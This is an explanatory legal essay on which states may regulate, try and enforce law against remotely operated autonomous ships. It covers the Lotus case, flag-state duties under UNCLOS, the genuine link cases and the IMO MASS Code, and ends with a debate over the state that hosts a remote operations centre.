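# Jurisdiction over AI systems that are run from one state and act in another

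## What jurisdiction is, and which states can claim an AI system

Jurisdiction, in international law, is a state's legal power over people, property and conduct. A state mostly uses it at home, where its parliament makes rules for the people on its territory, its courts try them and its police arrest them. But states also apply their law to things that happen abroad, and do so more than they used to. In a 2006 study, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of experts that drafts and clarifies international law, attributed this largely to growing movement across borders and the rising number of multinational companies (*Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, published by the UN in 2014).

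The software, people and companies behind an AI system can be in different countries. Software may steer a ship through one state's waters while the person who supervises it sits in a second state and the company that wrote it has its offices in a third. A connecting factor is a fact, such as registration or the place of harm, that ties a case to one state's law. In an ordinary car accident, the connecting factors usually all point to the same state, but a remotely supervised system can have half a dozen that point to different states.

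### Three powers

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of its courts to hear a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel compliance by inspection, seizure, arrest or penalty. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges from the American Society of International Law, takes this division from the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), an influential summary of American law.

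Each power has its own limits, and those on enforcement are by far the strictest. A state's officers may investigate or make arrests in another state only with that state's consent. The American Society of International Law notes that the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the American court had jurisdiction over the case and American law properly applied to it. American courts may, however, enforce a foreign judgment against assets in the United States even if they could not have heard the case themselves.

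Britain's Online Safety Act shows that a state can apply its law to foreign companies and still have difficulty enforcing it. The act places safety duties on websites with users in the UK, including those run by foreign companies, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies that breach them. Ofcom's online-safety director told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million, and that two providers had paid a total of £135,000 (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Where a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can obtain a judgment debt from a British court and send in bailiffs. Where it has none, recovery can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

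The American message board 4chan owes the British regulator Ofcom £520,000, as Scottish Legal News reported in *And finally… spin your wheels*. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a federal court in Washington that dismissed 4chan's suit against Ofcom but added that American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments". Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and writes as an advocate, and the court did not need the remark to decide the suit. Still, Ofcom's chief executive has told a Commons committee that Ofcom may at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money. The fine remains valid in British law, but 4chan has nothing in Britain for Ofcom to seize.

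Some disputes are about whether a state has the power to prescribe at all. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has been contesting a £7.5 million British fine, and the Court of Appeal set aside three days in October 2026 for the case. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company relies on its clients being foreign police forces, while the campaign group Privacy International replies that this does not exempt it from UK data-protection law. If Clearview is right, the UK had no power to impose the fine, so the question of collecting it does not arise.

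Jurisdiction to adjudicate requires some link between the court and the defendant. Since 1945, American courts have asked whether an absent defendant has "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. In 2014, the US Supreme Court added that a multinational company need not defend a claim there over wrongs committed entirely overseas unless the company is "essentially at home" there or the claim itself has a sufficient local link.

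### The grounds for prescribing law

Territory is the oldest and least disputed ground for jurisdiction. Under subjective territoriality, a state may apply its law to conduct that begins on its territory, even if the harm happens elsewhere. Under objective territoriality, it may apply its law to conduct that begins abroad and is completed on its territory. If a man fires a rifle across a border and kills someone on the other side, both states can treat the killing as a crime committed on their territory, the shooter's state under the first principle and the victim's state under the second.

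Objective territoriality requires that an element of the offence, such as the death in a manslaughter case, take place in the state that claims jurisdiction. Under the effects doctrine, a substantial effect within the territory is enough, according to the International Law Commission, whose definitions the American Society of International Law reproduces. The standard examples come from competition law, where companies that meet abroad and agree to fix prices may do nothing in the country whose consumers then pay more. An American appeals court treated liability for such conduct as settled law in 1945, in a case against the Aluminum Company of America.

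The law is less settled on how large the effect must be and whether anyone must have intended it. The 1987 *Restatement (Third)* covers conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect". H2O's open casebook *Territorial Principle* reproduces the later Restatement (Fourth), which mentions only conduct that has such an effect. The change matters for AI systems because many of their harms are accidents, and a failed attack may have little or no effect.

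Other grounds for jurisdiction depend on nationality. A state may regulate its own nationals anywhere, on the theory that they owe it obedience even abroad. Companies have a nationality too, but states determine it in different ways. American statutes sometimes use the place of incorporation, sometimes the principal place of business, and sometimes both. A state may also claim jurisdiction because the victim was its national. This ground, called passive personality, has long been more controversial than the nationality of the actor, because it could apply the criminal law of a tourist's home state wherever the tourist went.

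The protective principle lets a state claim jurisdiction over a small class of acts against the state itself, such as espionage, counterfeiting its currency or falsifying its official documents, regardless of the offender's nationality or where the act took place. The last ground, universality, lets any state prosecute piracy, genocide and a few other crimes that concern all states. It is of little use when a machine causes an ordinary accident.

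These grounds overlap, and there is no agreed ranking among them. The *Restatement (Third)* proposed that even a state with a good ground should hold back where applying its law would be unreasonable. But the US Supreme Court declined to use this test in a 1993 case, and in 2004 it dismissed case-by-case balancing of this kind as "too complex to prove workable".

### The Lotus case

The best-known judgment on jurisdiction arose from a collision at sea. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, five or six nautical miles north of Cape Sigri on Lesbos. The collier broke in two and sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. The French crew rescued ten others, including the collier's captain, Hassan Bey, and the *Lotus* reached Constantinople the next day.

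On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and Hassan Bey without first notifying the French consul-general. The public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter on the complaint of the victims' families. Demons objected that a Turkish court could not try him. The court disagreed and on 15 September sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier sentence. France had meanwhile protested and demanded Demons's release or the transfer of his case to the French courts. Turkey said it had no objection to taking the dispute to The Hague, and the two governments put it before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

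A 1923 treaty required France and Turkey to settle questions of jurisdiction by "the principles of international law". France argued that under those principles Turkey had to point to a rule that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice stated that, unless a rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of ...". Within its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to persons, property and acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. In today's terms, a state needs permission to enforce its laws abroad, but not to prescribe or adjudicate at home on matters abroad.

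The judges then considered whether any of France's three arguments established a prohibition. France argued that a state could not prosecute a foreigner for an offence abroad merely because the victim was its national. The judges left that question open because Turkey had a better ground for jurisdiction. The deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated for this purpose like Turkish territory. France also argued that only the flag state, where a ship is registered, had jurisdiction over what happened on board on the high seas. The judges agreed that no other state could act on board, so another state's warship would have broken the law by sending someone aboard to take evidence. But this did not prevent Turkey from trying the French officer later, in Turkey.

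Finally, France claimed a special rule for collisions, arguing that states hardly ever prosecuted foreign officers for them. The judges replied that such restraint proves a legal rule only if states held back because they felt bound to. National courts had ruled both ways, and France itself apparently did not protest when an Italian court tried an earlier collision case. So both states had jurisdiction. The negligence started on the *Lotus* and took effect on the *Boz-Kourt*, and the judges thought it natural for each state to be able to deal with the incident as a whole.

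The judges split six to six, and President Max Huber's casting vote decided the case for Turkey on 7 September 1927. The even split slightly overstates the support for France, because one of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to the link between the prosecution and a Turkish article that let Turkey punish foreigners for offences abroad against Turkish subjects.

Almost nobody now disputes the limit on enforcement abroad, but the freedom to prescribe is disputed. Judge Loder, dissenting in *Lotus*, reduced it to the claim that "everything which is not prohibited is permitted", which he thought contrary to the spirit of international law. In his view, a state's criminal law could not reach a foreigner's act on foreign soil without trespassing on another sovereign. Decades later, three judges of the International Court of Justice called the position in *Lotus* "the high water mark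 of laissez-faire in international relations". Serdy (2026), in a centenary defence of the judgment, observes that modern textbooks instead start with a state's jurisdiction over its territory and then add a limited number of situations outside it. This is why lawyers today talk of grounds of jurisdiction.

Defenders of the judgment think its critics attack the wrong thing. Csernus (2023), in *Might contain traces of Lotus*, notes that Loder's phrase summarised Turkey's argument and meant something different from what the majority wrote. Serdy separates the broad principle from a narrow rule, under which both flag states may prosecute after a collision if at least one element of the offence occurred aboard the prosecuting state's ship. The narrow rule is enough to decide the case and is safer to rely on, since it also fits the modern list of grounds. The broad principle matters where a state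 has no accepted ground for jurisdiction but no clear rule prohibits its claim, as will be true of some claims over AI systems.

States disliked the *Lotus* result for collisions and changed it by treaty, in 1952, in 1958 and again in UNCLOS, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. After a collision on the high seas, only the flag state of the accused's ship or the accused's state of nationality may now prosecute. Csernus treats this as an exception that leaves *Lotus* standing elsewhere, and the *Enrica Lexie* arbitration of 2020 supports him. After Italian marines on a merchant ship shot two Indian fishermen, the arbitrators found that the shooting was not an incident of navigation and that India and Italy both had jurisdiction. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had ruled the other way in 2019, in the *Norstar* case, where a majority held, with seven judges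 dissenting, that states may not even extend their laws to the lawful activities of foreign ships on the high seas.

### Regulation, crime and private claims

One accident can lead to several kinds of proceedings, and the facts that count for one may be irrelevant to another. In public regulation, a state sets conditions for an activity and can withdraw a licence, order an inspection or impose a fine. Its jurisdiction usually rests on registration, the place where a business is established or the market the business serves. Criminal law punishes a person, so jurisdiction depends on where the offence took place and the nationality of the people involved, and a state can do little to enforce a sentence until it has the offender in custody. This difference arose in the *Lotus* case, where France argued that the effective punishment for a bad captain was the loss of his certificate, a matter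 for his own state. The judges answered that Turkey had prosecuted a crime, not a breach of discipline.

Private disputes are different because a court that hears one may apply another country's law. A family that sues for a death has to find a court willing to hear the claim, and that court then decides whose rules on compensation apply. Businesses often choose the court and the law in advance in their contracts, but the victim of a collision has no contract with the ship's manager.

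A family awarded damages also has a fair chance of having the judgment recognized by a foreign court, while a government trying to collect a fine abroad has a poor one, as 4chan's case suggests. Civil and criminal powers differ even over a ship in a coastal state's own waters. *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping* (Stępień and Rivera León, 2025) points out that the criminal provisions of UNCLOS direct the coastal state's measures at the suspect, while the civil provisions let that state arrest the ship for debts and liabilities from its voyage through those waters.

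### An invented collision

Suppose a cargo ship registered in Panama has no crew on board. A Filipino operator supervises it from a remote operations centre in Antwerp, a company in Singapore manages it, and an American company supplied its navigation software. The ship hits a Dutch fishing boat and kills one of the boat's crew. Six states have some claim to apply their law.

| State | Link to the collision | Possible ground for applying its law | What it can reach at home |
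|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | Registration of the cargo ship | The flag state's authority over its ships | The ship's registration and its Panamanian certificates |
| Belgium | The operator worked in Antwerp | Territory where the conduct began | The operator, the centre and its records |
| Netherlands | The death occurred on a Dutch boat | Territory where the offence was completed; effects; nationality of the victim, if the dead crew member was Dutch | The fishing boat and its surviving crew; the cargo ship, if it enters a Dutch port |
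| Philippines | Nationality of the operator | Nationality of the actor | The operator, on returning home; any Philippine licence |
| Singapore | Management of the ship | Territory, for decisions taken there; nationality of the company, if incorporated there | The manager's offices, files and money |
| United States | Supply of the software | Nationality of the company; territory, if a fault arose in design work done there | The software company, its code and its assets |

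If the ships collided in another state's waters, that coastal state has its own territorial claim. A state whose port the cargo ship later enters, called a port state, may be able to detain it.

The big difference from 1926 is where the suspect is. Demons sailed into Constantinople, so Turkey could arrest him on its own territory, whereas the operator in Antwerp never comes near the Dutch boat. Stępień and Rivera León call this a paradox because the ship moves within one state's reach while the person who commands it is outside. They expect the state that hosts the operations centre to claim territorial jurisdiction because the ship is controlled from there, and they see nothing in current law to stop other states from claiming it too.

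There are five competing views on who should govern such a system. Some people favour the state of registration, because a single known law then follows the system wherever it goes. Others favour the state where the operator sits, because inspectors and police there can reach the operator. A third group favours the state that suffers the harm, because its residents had no say in how the system was run. A fourth favours the home state of the company in control, because the company takes the important decisions and has the money to pay for them. A fifth would give several states jurisdiction at once and have them agree on who acts first.

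## The view that the state of registration should govern

Shipping has the oldest working rule for which state governs a machine that crosses borders. The owner enters the ship in one state's register, the ship flies that state's flag, and that state's law applies on board wherever the ship goes. Supporters of registration as the connecting factor would keep this rule for ships with no crew, or with only a supervisor in an office ashore.

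### The case for the flag

A cargo ship may cross the waters of a dozen states in one voyage. If each state could set its own rules for the hull, the steering software and the number of people on watch, no ship could satisfy them all, because operators can't refit a ship at every border. Registration gives the builder, the insurer and the operator one set of rules before construction starts. Article 21 of UNCLOS supports this approach by barring coastal states from applying their own rules on design, construction, manning or equipment to foreign ships passing through their territorial sea, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones.

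Registration is also public. A ship has its home port's name on its stern and its flag state in its papers, so a harbour master or a victim's lawyer can find out which state is responsible for it without first learning who owns it, where its supervisor works or who wrote its software.

A ship keeps the same flag throughout a voyage. This matters more for remotely supervised ships than for ordinary ones, because their other connecting factors can change on the way. The MASS Code, a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships that took effect in July 2026, allows several masters to take charge in turn on one voyage and one control centre to hand a ship over to another. If the law followed the operator, the rules on board could change in mid-ocean when a shift in Antwerp handed over to a shift in Singapore.

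A flag state can also act before anything goes wrong. In the invented collision, the Netherlands has little basis for acting until the ship hits a Dutch boat, but Panama can set conditions, send surveyors and withdraw certificates from the day it registers the ship. On the high seas, where no state may claim territory, a ship without a flag would have no government with a duty to supervise it.

### Three articles of UNCLOS

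The basic rules for ships are in Part VII of UNCLOS. Article 91 gives a ship the nationality of its flag state, article 92 generally gives that state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, and article 94 lists the state's duties.

Under article 91, each state decides which ships it will register and on what conditions. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly, and that state must issue papers to show it. There must be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the article does not define the phrase.

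Article 92 allows a ship only one flag. On the high seas the flag state's jurisdiction is exclusive, with exceptions such as any state's right to seize a pirate ship. The owner may not change the flag during a voyage or in a port of call unless the ship really changes hands or moves to another register. A ship that sails under two flags and uses whichever is convenient can rely on neither, and other states may treat it as having no nationality, so an operator cannot avoid an inspection by producing a second flag.

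Article 94 requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register of ships and apply its law to each ship and its master, officers and crew. It must also take measures for safety at sea, covering construction, equipment, manning, training, communications and the prevention of collisions. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and a suitably qualified master and officers must be in charge. Under paragraph 5, these measures must conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices".

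Under the second-to-last paragraph, any state with clear grounds to believe that the flag state has not controlled a ship properly may report the facts to it, and the flag state must then investigate and, if appropriate, fix the problem. The last paragraph requires the flag state to hold an inquiry into accidents on the high seas that kill or seriously injure foreigners, or seriously damage foreign ships or the marine environment.

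Nothing in this list requires the master to be on board. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, observes that the drafters of UNCLOS had conventional shipping in mind but did not make legal command depend on being on the bridge. On this reading, the flag state's arrangements must produce qualified and effective control, so Panama breaches article 94 if the person in charge of its ship cannot control it, whether that person is on the bridge or in Antwerp. One test of this control is the duty to rescue in article 98, which obliges flag states to require their masters to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can do that only if the ship has rescue equipment that works with nobody on board.

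### What a genuine link requires

Some ship registers attract foreign owners with low fees and light supervision, and governments have long argued over whether other states must recognise their flags. The leading case is *Navire « Saiga » (No. 2)* (1999), which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in a dispute between Guinea and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats at sea. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent, but a Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish company managed it, a Swiss company had chartered it, and the master and crew were Ukrainian. According to a press release on the judgment (ITLOS, 1999), the ship supplied gas oil to three fishing vessels on 27 October 1997, about 22 nautical miles from the Guinean island of Alcatraz. The next morning, when by its own logbook it was south of Guinea's exclusive economic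 zone (the belt of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources), a Guinean patrol boat attacked and arrested it. Guinea took the ship and crew to Conakry and detained the master.

Guinea argued that Saint Vincent could not bring a claim over the ship, first because the ship had no nationality on the day of the arrest. Its provisional certificate of registration had expired on 12 September and the permanent one dated from 28 November. Saint Vincent answered that a certificate, like a passport, is evidence of nationality and not its source. The judges treated nationality as a question of fact and found for Saint Vincent. The stern showed Kingstown as the home port, the ship's seal and charter contract indicated the same flag, and Saint Vincent had acted as the flag state throughout. Guinea could have consulted the register, yet it did not question the ship's nationality until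 October 1998, a year after the arrest.

Guinea's argument about the genuine link could also be made against a remotely operated ship today. Guinea argued that a state cannot perform the duties of a flag state unless it has power over the ship's owner or operator. It said that Saint Vincent had no such power over the owner or operator of the *Saiga*, so there was no genuine link and Guinea did not have to recognise the flag. Saint Vincent replied that a company formed there represented the owner, and that classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships for governments, surveyed the ship at least once a year on Saint Vincent's behalf.

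The judges noted that in 1956 the International Law Commission had proposed that other states need recognise a ship's nationality only if there was a genuine link. States left that condition out of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, and UNCLOS followed the 1958 text. The judges also found nothing in article 94 that lets a state refuse recognition because the flag state controls its ship badly. The remedy there is to report the facts to the flag state. They concluded that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration.

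Guinea also objected that Saint Vincent could not claim on behalf of people who were not its nationals. The judges answered that UNCLOS treats the ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as a unit linked to the flag state, whatever their nationalities. They reasoned that crews are multinational and change often, and that one container ship can carry goods for owners from many countries, so it would be a hardship if everyone involved had to seek protection from their own government.

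ITLOS confirmed both readings in 2014, in the *M/V Virginia G* case. Guinea-Bissau had arrested a Panamanian tanker for refuelling fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone and argued that the ship had no genuine link with Panama. The judges held that a genuine link is not a precondition for registering a ship. They interpreted the term to mean that, once a ship is registered, the flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over it so that it operates in accordance with generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices. They saw no reason to doubt that Panama had exercised such control.

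Under these judgments, Panama may register a ship whose manager is in Singapore and whose operator is in Antwerp, and other states must recognise the flag. The phrase about every person involved in the ship's operations is wide enough to cover the operator in Antwerp. But both cases concerned a flag state's claims against another state, and neither gave a flag state power to enforce its law on foreign soil. Panama also takes on a heavy duty, because under *Virginia G* its control is judged against international standards. Those standards fill several long conventions for ordinary ships, but the first general set for crewless ships is the MASS Code.

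### How the MASS Code builds on the flag

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code supplements the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, and applies to cargo ships under that treaty. A ship with a crew on board can still fall under the Code if software or people elsewhere perform functions that the crew would otherwise perform.

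The Code gives most decisions to "the Administration". It adopts the definitions in SOLAS, where the Administration is the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. The flag state also decides whether the Code applies to a given ship, because the Code applies only where the Administration considers other rules impracticable or insufficient.

To get approval under the Code for the Panamanian ship in the invented collision, the owner or another applicant would first give Panama a description of the planned operation, covering which tasks software will do, which tasks people will do and where those people will be. Panama and the applicant would agree on how to judge the ship's safety against that of a conventional ship. A risk assessment, simulations and full-scale tests would follow before final approval. Panama may issue provisional certificates for the tests, limited to a certain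 period and area.

According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, some delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these provisional certificates, and wanted the Code to settle it. The adopted text leaves this to the Administration, and so to the flag state, but has no rule for tests in another state's waters.

Whatever the mode of operation, a human master should be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship from which some or all of its functions can be operated, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master in turn during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The navigation software should not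 follow a voyage plan that the master has not approved. These arrangements let Panama identify one qualified human in charge, as article 94 requires.

The rest of the system consists of documents, and nearly all of them come from the flag state.

| Document | What it covers | Who issues or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate | One ship, with a record that lists the remote operations centres approved for it | The flag state, or an organisation it recognises |
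| Centre certificate | One centre's operation of one ship, with any restrictions and the quality of the connection | The flag state, or an organisation it recognises |
| Safe-manning document for the ship | The people needed to run the ship, and which of them work on board or ashore | The flag state |
| Safe-manning document for the centre | The staff the centre needs for that one ship | The flag state |
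| Master plan | Watchkeeping and other tasks at a centre that operates several ships | Every flag state that issued a manning document covered by the plan |

The list of approved centres gives the flag state control over who operates the ship. If the manager wants to move the work from Antwerp to a cheaper office elsewhere, the list has to change, and any change requires a new survey of the ship. The new centre also needs its own certificate, issued after surveyors inspect the centre and test it with the ship.

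Suppose the Antwerp centre also takes on a Liberian ship and a Norwegian one. It should then hold a centre certificate and a manning document from each ship's government, and it needs one master plan that all three governments approve. Since the same staff may watch all three ships, each government has a say in how many ships each person watches. Belgium has no approval role unless the centre also operates a Belgian ship.

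The arrangement is weaker when a centre has a serious fault. If Panama withdraws its centre certificate, it should review how this affects the ship's own safety certificate and any other certificates it has issued to the centre. But the Code has no provision for Panama to tell Liberia or Norway, whose ships the same people operate from the same room. A fault that one flag state discovers could stay unknown to the others for some time.

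A change of flag cancels the ship's certificates under the Code, including the centre's certificate for that ship. The new flag state should issue new ones only when it is "fully satisfied" that the ship complies, so a buyer cannot take over the previous flag state's approval. How much protection this offers depends on how thoroughly the new state checks the ship.

### Where a centre may be

The Code has no rule on which country a centre may be in. The closest provision, in chapter 18, is that a centre should be "at a suitable location to enable the safe and secure remote operation". The criteria that follow are technical, such as protection against intruders, a reliable connection, enough qualified staff and tamper-proof data storage. The design of a control station should also ensure that its location does not affect its ability to control the ship. A well-equipped office in any country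 could meet these requirements. The certificate form has an entry for the centre's "physical address or other", which seems to allow even a centre without a fixed address.

Under Chapter 11, the company that runs the ship normally extends its safety procedures to the centre. If the flag state agrees, a company that runs only centres can instead set up its own safety management system and obtain its own certificates. Specialist firms could then operate ships for many owners under many flags.

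Under chapter 14, remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping requires. There is no special rule for operators who live or work outside the flag state. The flag state may treat a remote operators' centre ashore as a place "directly associated" with the ship's bridge, which extends the bridge's watchkeeping rules to the centre. For watchkeeping, an office in Antwerp could then count as part of a Panamanian ship. At the May session one delegation warned that there was too little experience with such centres to decide whether this was right.

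The Code therefore assumes that a flag state can supervise a centre wherever it is. However, *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land Based Remote Operation Centres* notes that an IMO working group recognised in 2023 that the flag state's jurisdiction may overlap with that of the state where the centre is located.

### Whether a voluntary code counts

Article 94(5) turns qualifying international technical standards into duties under the law of the sea, and *Virginia G* made that provision part of the genuine link. In 2016 the arbitrators in the *South China Sea* case held that article 94 incorporates the international regulations for preventing collisions, so a flag state whose government ships broke them had also breached UNCLOS.

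The MASS Code is not yet one of the generally accepted rules that article 94(5) requires flag states to follow. It is voluntary, its provisions use "should" rather than "shall", and it has been in effect only since July. Neves da Luz concludes that it cannot simply be equated with those rules. The preamble supports this conclusion, because it requires the Code to conform to the generally accepted rules, which would be odd if the Code were already one of them. If a flag state can ignore the Code without breaching article 94(5), the promise of one known law on every ocean seems weaker than its supporters suggest.

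The flag state's authority comes from Articles 92 and 94 of UNCLOS, not from the Code. Those articles give Panama jurisdiction over its ship and oblige it to put a qualified master in charge, whether or not it uses the Code. SOLAS and the collision regulations also still bind it. IMO wrote its older instruments for ships with a crew on board, and where a crewless ship cannot meet them, the flag state has to grant an exemption or accept an equivalent arrangement. The Code gives it a tested way to do that and a record to show other states. Flag states have good reason to use the Code, because the older rules alone fit crewless ships badly.

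Article 94(5) also leaves room for voluntary standards. It covers "procedures and practices" as well as regulations, and these need only be generally accepted, not binding by treaty. If enough flag states certified ships under the Code, it could become an accepted practice. Beckman (2022), in *1982 UNCLOS, MASS and IMO Instruments*, describes UNCLOS as a framework that its drafters intended IMO instruments to update, so that lawyers can read the duties of flag states in light of whatever IMO adopts on autonomous ships. On that approach, the Code would help to explain what "effectively" means in article 94(1), whether or not it qualified under paragraph 5.

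Beckman's approach is more useful for now, because little practice exists so far. At the May session, Japan reported on trials with four vessels and two centres, and Russia reported on its experience with ships under its own flag. The objection is therefore right about paragraph 5 for now. The drawback is a loss of uniformity, since Panama and Norway may lawfully set different requirements for the same centre in Antwerp.

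### The road to a binding code

IMO intends to end the doubt by making a version of the Code mandatory through SOLAS. The timetable set out after the May session (IMO 2026) begins with a trial period called the experience-building phase. Drafting of the mandatory code follows in 2028, with adoption due by 1 July 2030 and entry into force planned for 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group on autonomous ships admitted that the timetable was ambitious but kept it, on the understanding that the committee might have to revisit it.

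The committee agreed in May to hold the trial period, but the working group ran out of time to design it and left the task to the next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so in early December it had not yet met. None of the binding amendments listed for adoption there concern autonomous ships. The draft instructions on autonomous ships call for a framework for the trial period, a form for reporting experience, a specification for a database of the reports, and requests to the technical sub-committees that will review the Code. The U.S. Coast Guard, in *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), expects the data to show where the Code needs amendment.

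Neves da Luz would have the trials cover difficult situations, such as handovers between centres, poor connections, competing alarms from several ships and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Counting accident-free voyages would show much less about whether a master ashore is really in control.

Flag states' ability to oversee autonomous ships also needs testing. The committee heard in May that many developing countries lack the technical experts and institutions to do so. Panama and Liberia, which have two of the world's largest registers, are developing countries. The classification societies they recognise would probably do much of the inspection in Antwerp, but the flag state would keep the legal duty to exercise effective control.

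## The view that the state where the operator sits should govern

Panama can set conditions for the remote operations centre in Antwerp, certify it and withdraw the certificate, but it cannot send officers inside without Belgium's consent. Some lawyers therefore argue that the host state, where the operator sits, should have the main say, because only its officials can search the control room, seize the records and arrest the operator.

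### What only the host state can do

The host state's legal ground for jurisdiction is that the operator is on its territory. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Ships* points out that a master on board is normally under the flag state's jurisdiction, but a master ashore also comes under the law of the state where he or she is. Opinio Juris' *Is the Captain a Code?* (2026) calls the master the "personal jurisdictional pivot" through whom the flag state exercises its authority over a ship. If the master of a Panamanian-flagged ship works in Antwerp, Panama's main point of contact with the ship is in Belgium.

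After an accident, the centre's records may show who was at fault. According to Neves da Luz, the MASS Code recommends keeping them for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the operator and the software did, and making them available to flag states and accident investigators. Belgian police with a warrant can copy them the same day. Panama has to rely on the company's cooperation or ask Belgium for help, and formal requests between governments often take longer than 30 days.

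The host state's police also matter if someone attacks the centre. Halog and Margat's *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land Based Remote Operation Centres* discusses an example from another scholar, Yurika, in which attackers get into a centre in Belgium that controls a foreign ship. The flag state has a duty to keep its ship safe, but only Belgium can enter the building to stop the attackers, and it would probably prosecute them itself.

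Sometimes the operator is using the system to commit a crime. Petrig (2021), in *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of 'ship'*, reports that smugglers have moved drugs in remote-controlled boats, notably in the Adriatic, and that they are less likely to be arrested because they are far from the scene. A coastguard that stops such a boat finds the cargo but no suspect, so any arrest has to happen where the operator is.

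A host state could also deal with a centre as a whole, whereas each flag state certifies it only for its own ships. A Belgian inspector would see all the screens and could count how many ships each person is watching. Belgium could impose binding qualifications on everyone who works at the centre. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska (2024), in *Regulatory Approach to Remote Operator and Remote Operations Center*, note that the 1978 convention on seafarers' training covers only people on board, and the MASS Code's equivalent for people ashore is voluntary.

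The Belgian company Seafar already steers inland barges from a control room in Antwerp, although UNCLOS does not govern rivers and canals, which have their own rules.

### Whether the flag state's authority stops at the shore

Halog and Margat argue that the law of the sea does not give a flag state adequate authority over a centre abroad, so a state may not register a crewless ship operated from a centre in another country. Under that rule, Panama would have to refuse to register the ship in the invented collision, or require its manager to move the work from Antwerp to Panama.

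Halog and Margat begin with the scope of UNCLOS. The articles on nationality, exclusive jurisdiction and the duties of flag states are all in Part VII, which article 86 applies to the high seas. Other articles extend the rules on flag states to the exclusive economic zone and, by implication, to the territorial sea, but none extends them to land. Halog and Margat infer that article 94 does not apply directly to an office in Antwerp, though they admit that most scholars assume it does.

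The weakest step in this argument is reading article 86 as a limit on where the people who run a ship may be. Flag states have always carried out many of their article 94 duties ashore, such as keeping registers, licensing officers and holding inquiries. Article 97, also in Part VII, limits which courts may try people after a collision, and those courts are on land. Article 86 is better understood as identifying only the waters where a ship must be for these rules to apply. Halog and Margat are right, however, that nothing in UNCLOS gives Panama a territorial claim to the building.

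Halog and Margat also consider whether the centre could count as part of the ship. Yoo and Shan have described the two as one "comprehensive system", since a crewless ship can't operate safely without the centre. Halog and Margat reply that UNCLOS treats ships as things that move and has separate rules for fixed installations. In the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration, the arbitrators held that a Russian oil platform was not a ship, so the activists who tried to board it could not have committed piracy against it. A centre in an office building is even less like a ship than an oil platform is.

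The idea of the ship as a unit, from the *Saiga* case, seems to help Panama more. Halog and Margat accept that it could extend the flag state's jurisdiction to the centre, but they would not rely on it. The judges developed it in 1999, before crewless ships were in use, for a case about people and cargo on board. Halog and Margat think states could one day treat centres as parts of ships, but that safety cannot wait for that practice to develop.

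Even if the building is not part of the ship, its staff might still be crew. Article 94 of UNCLOS obliges each flag state to assume jurisdiction over a ship's "master, officers and crew", whom it lists separately from the ship. Halog and Margat concede that the ordinary meaning of "crew" covers people ashore who do a crew's work. But because UNCLOS is a treaty about the sea, they read the word more narrowly, to cover only people on a seagoing ship.

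Halog and Margat acknowledge that most writers on the subject disagree. They cite Ringbom and Parlov, two maritime lawyers who define a crew by its work. Ringbom's *Autonomous Ships and the Flag State* (2025) covers the crewing rules in UNCLOS, and Parlov's *Remotely Controlled Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025) covers the genuine link.

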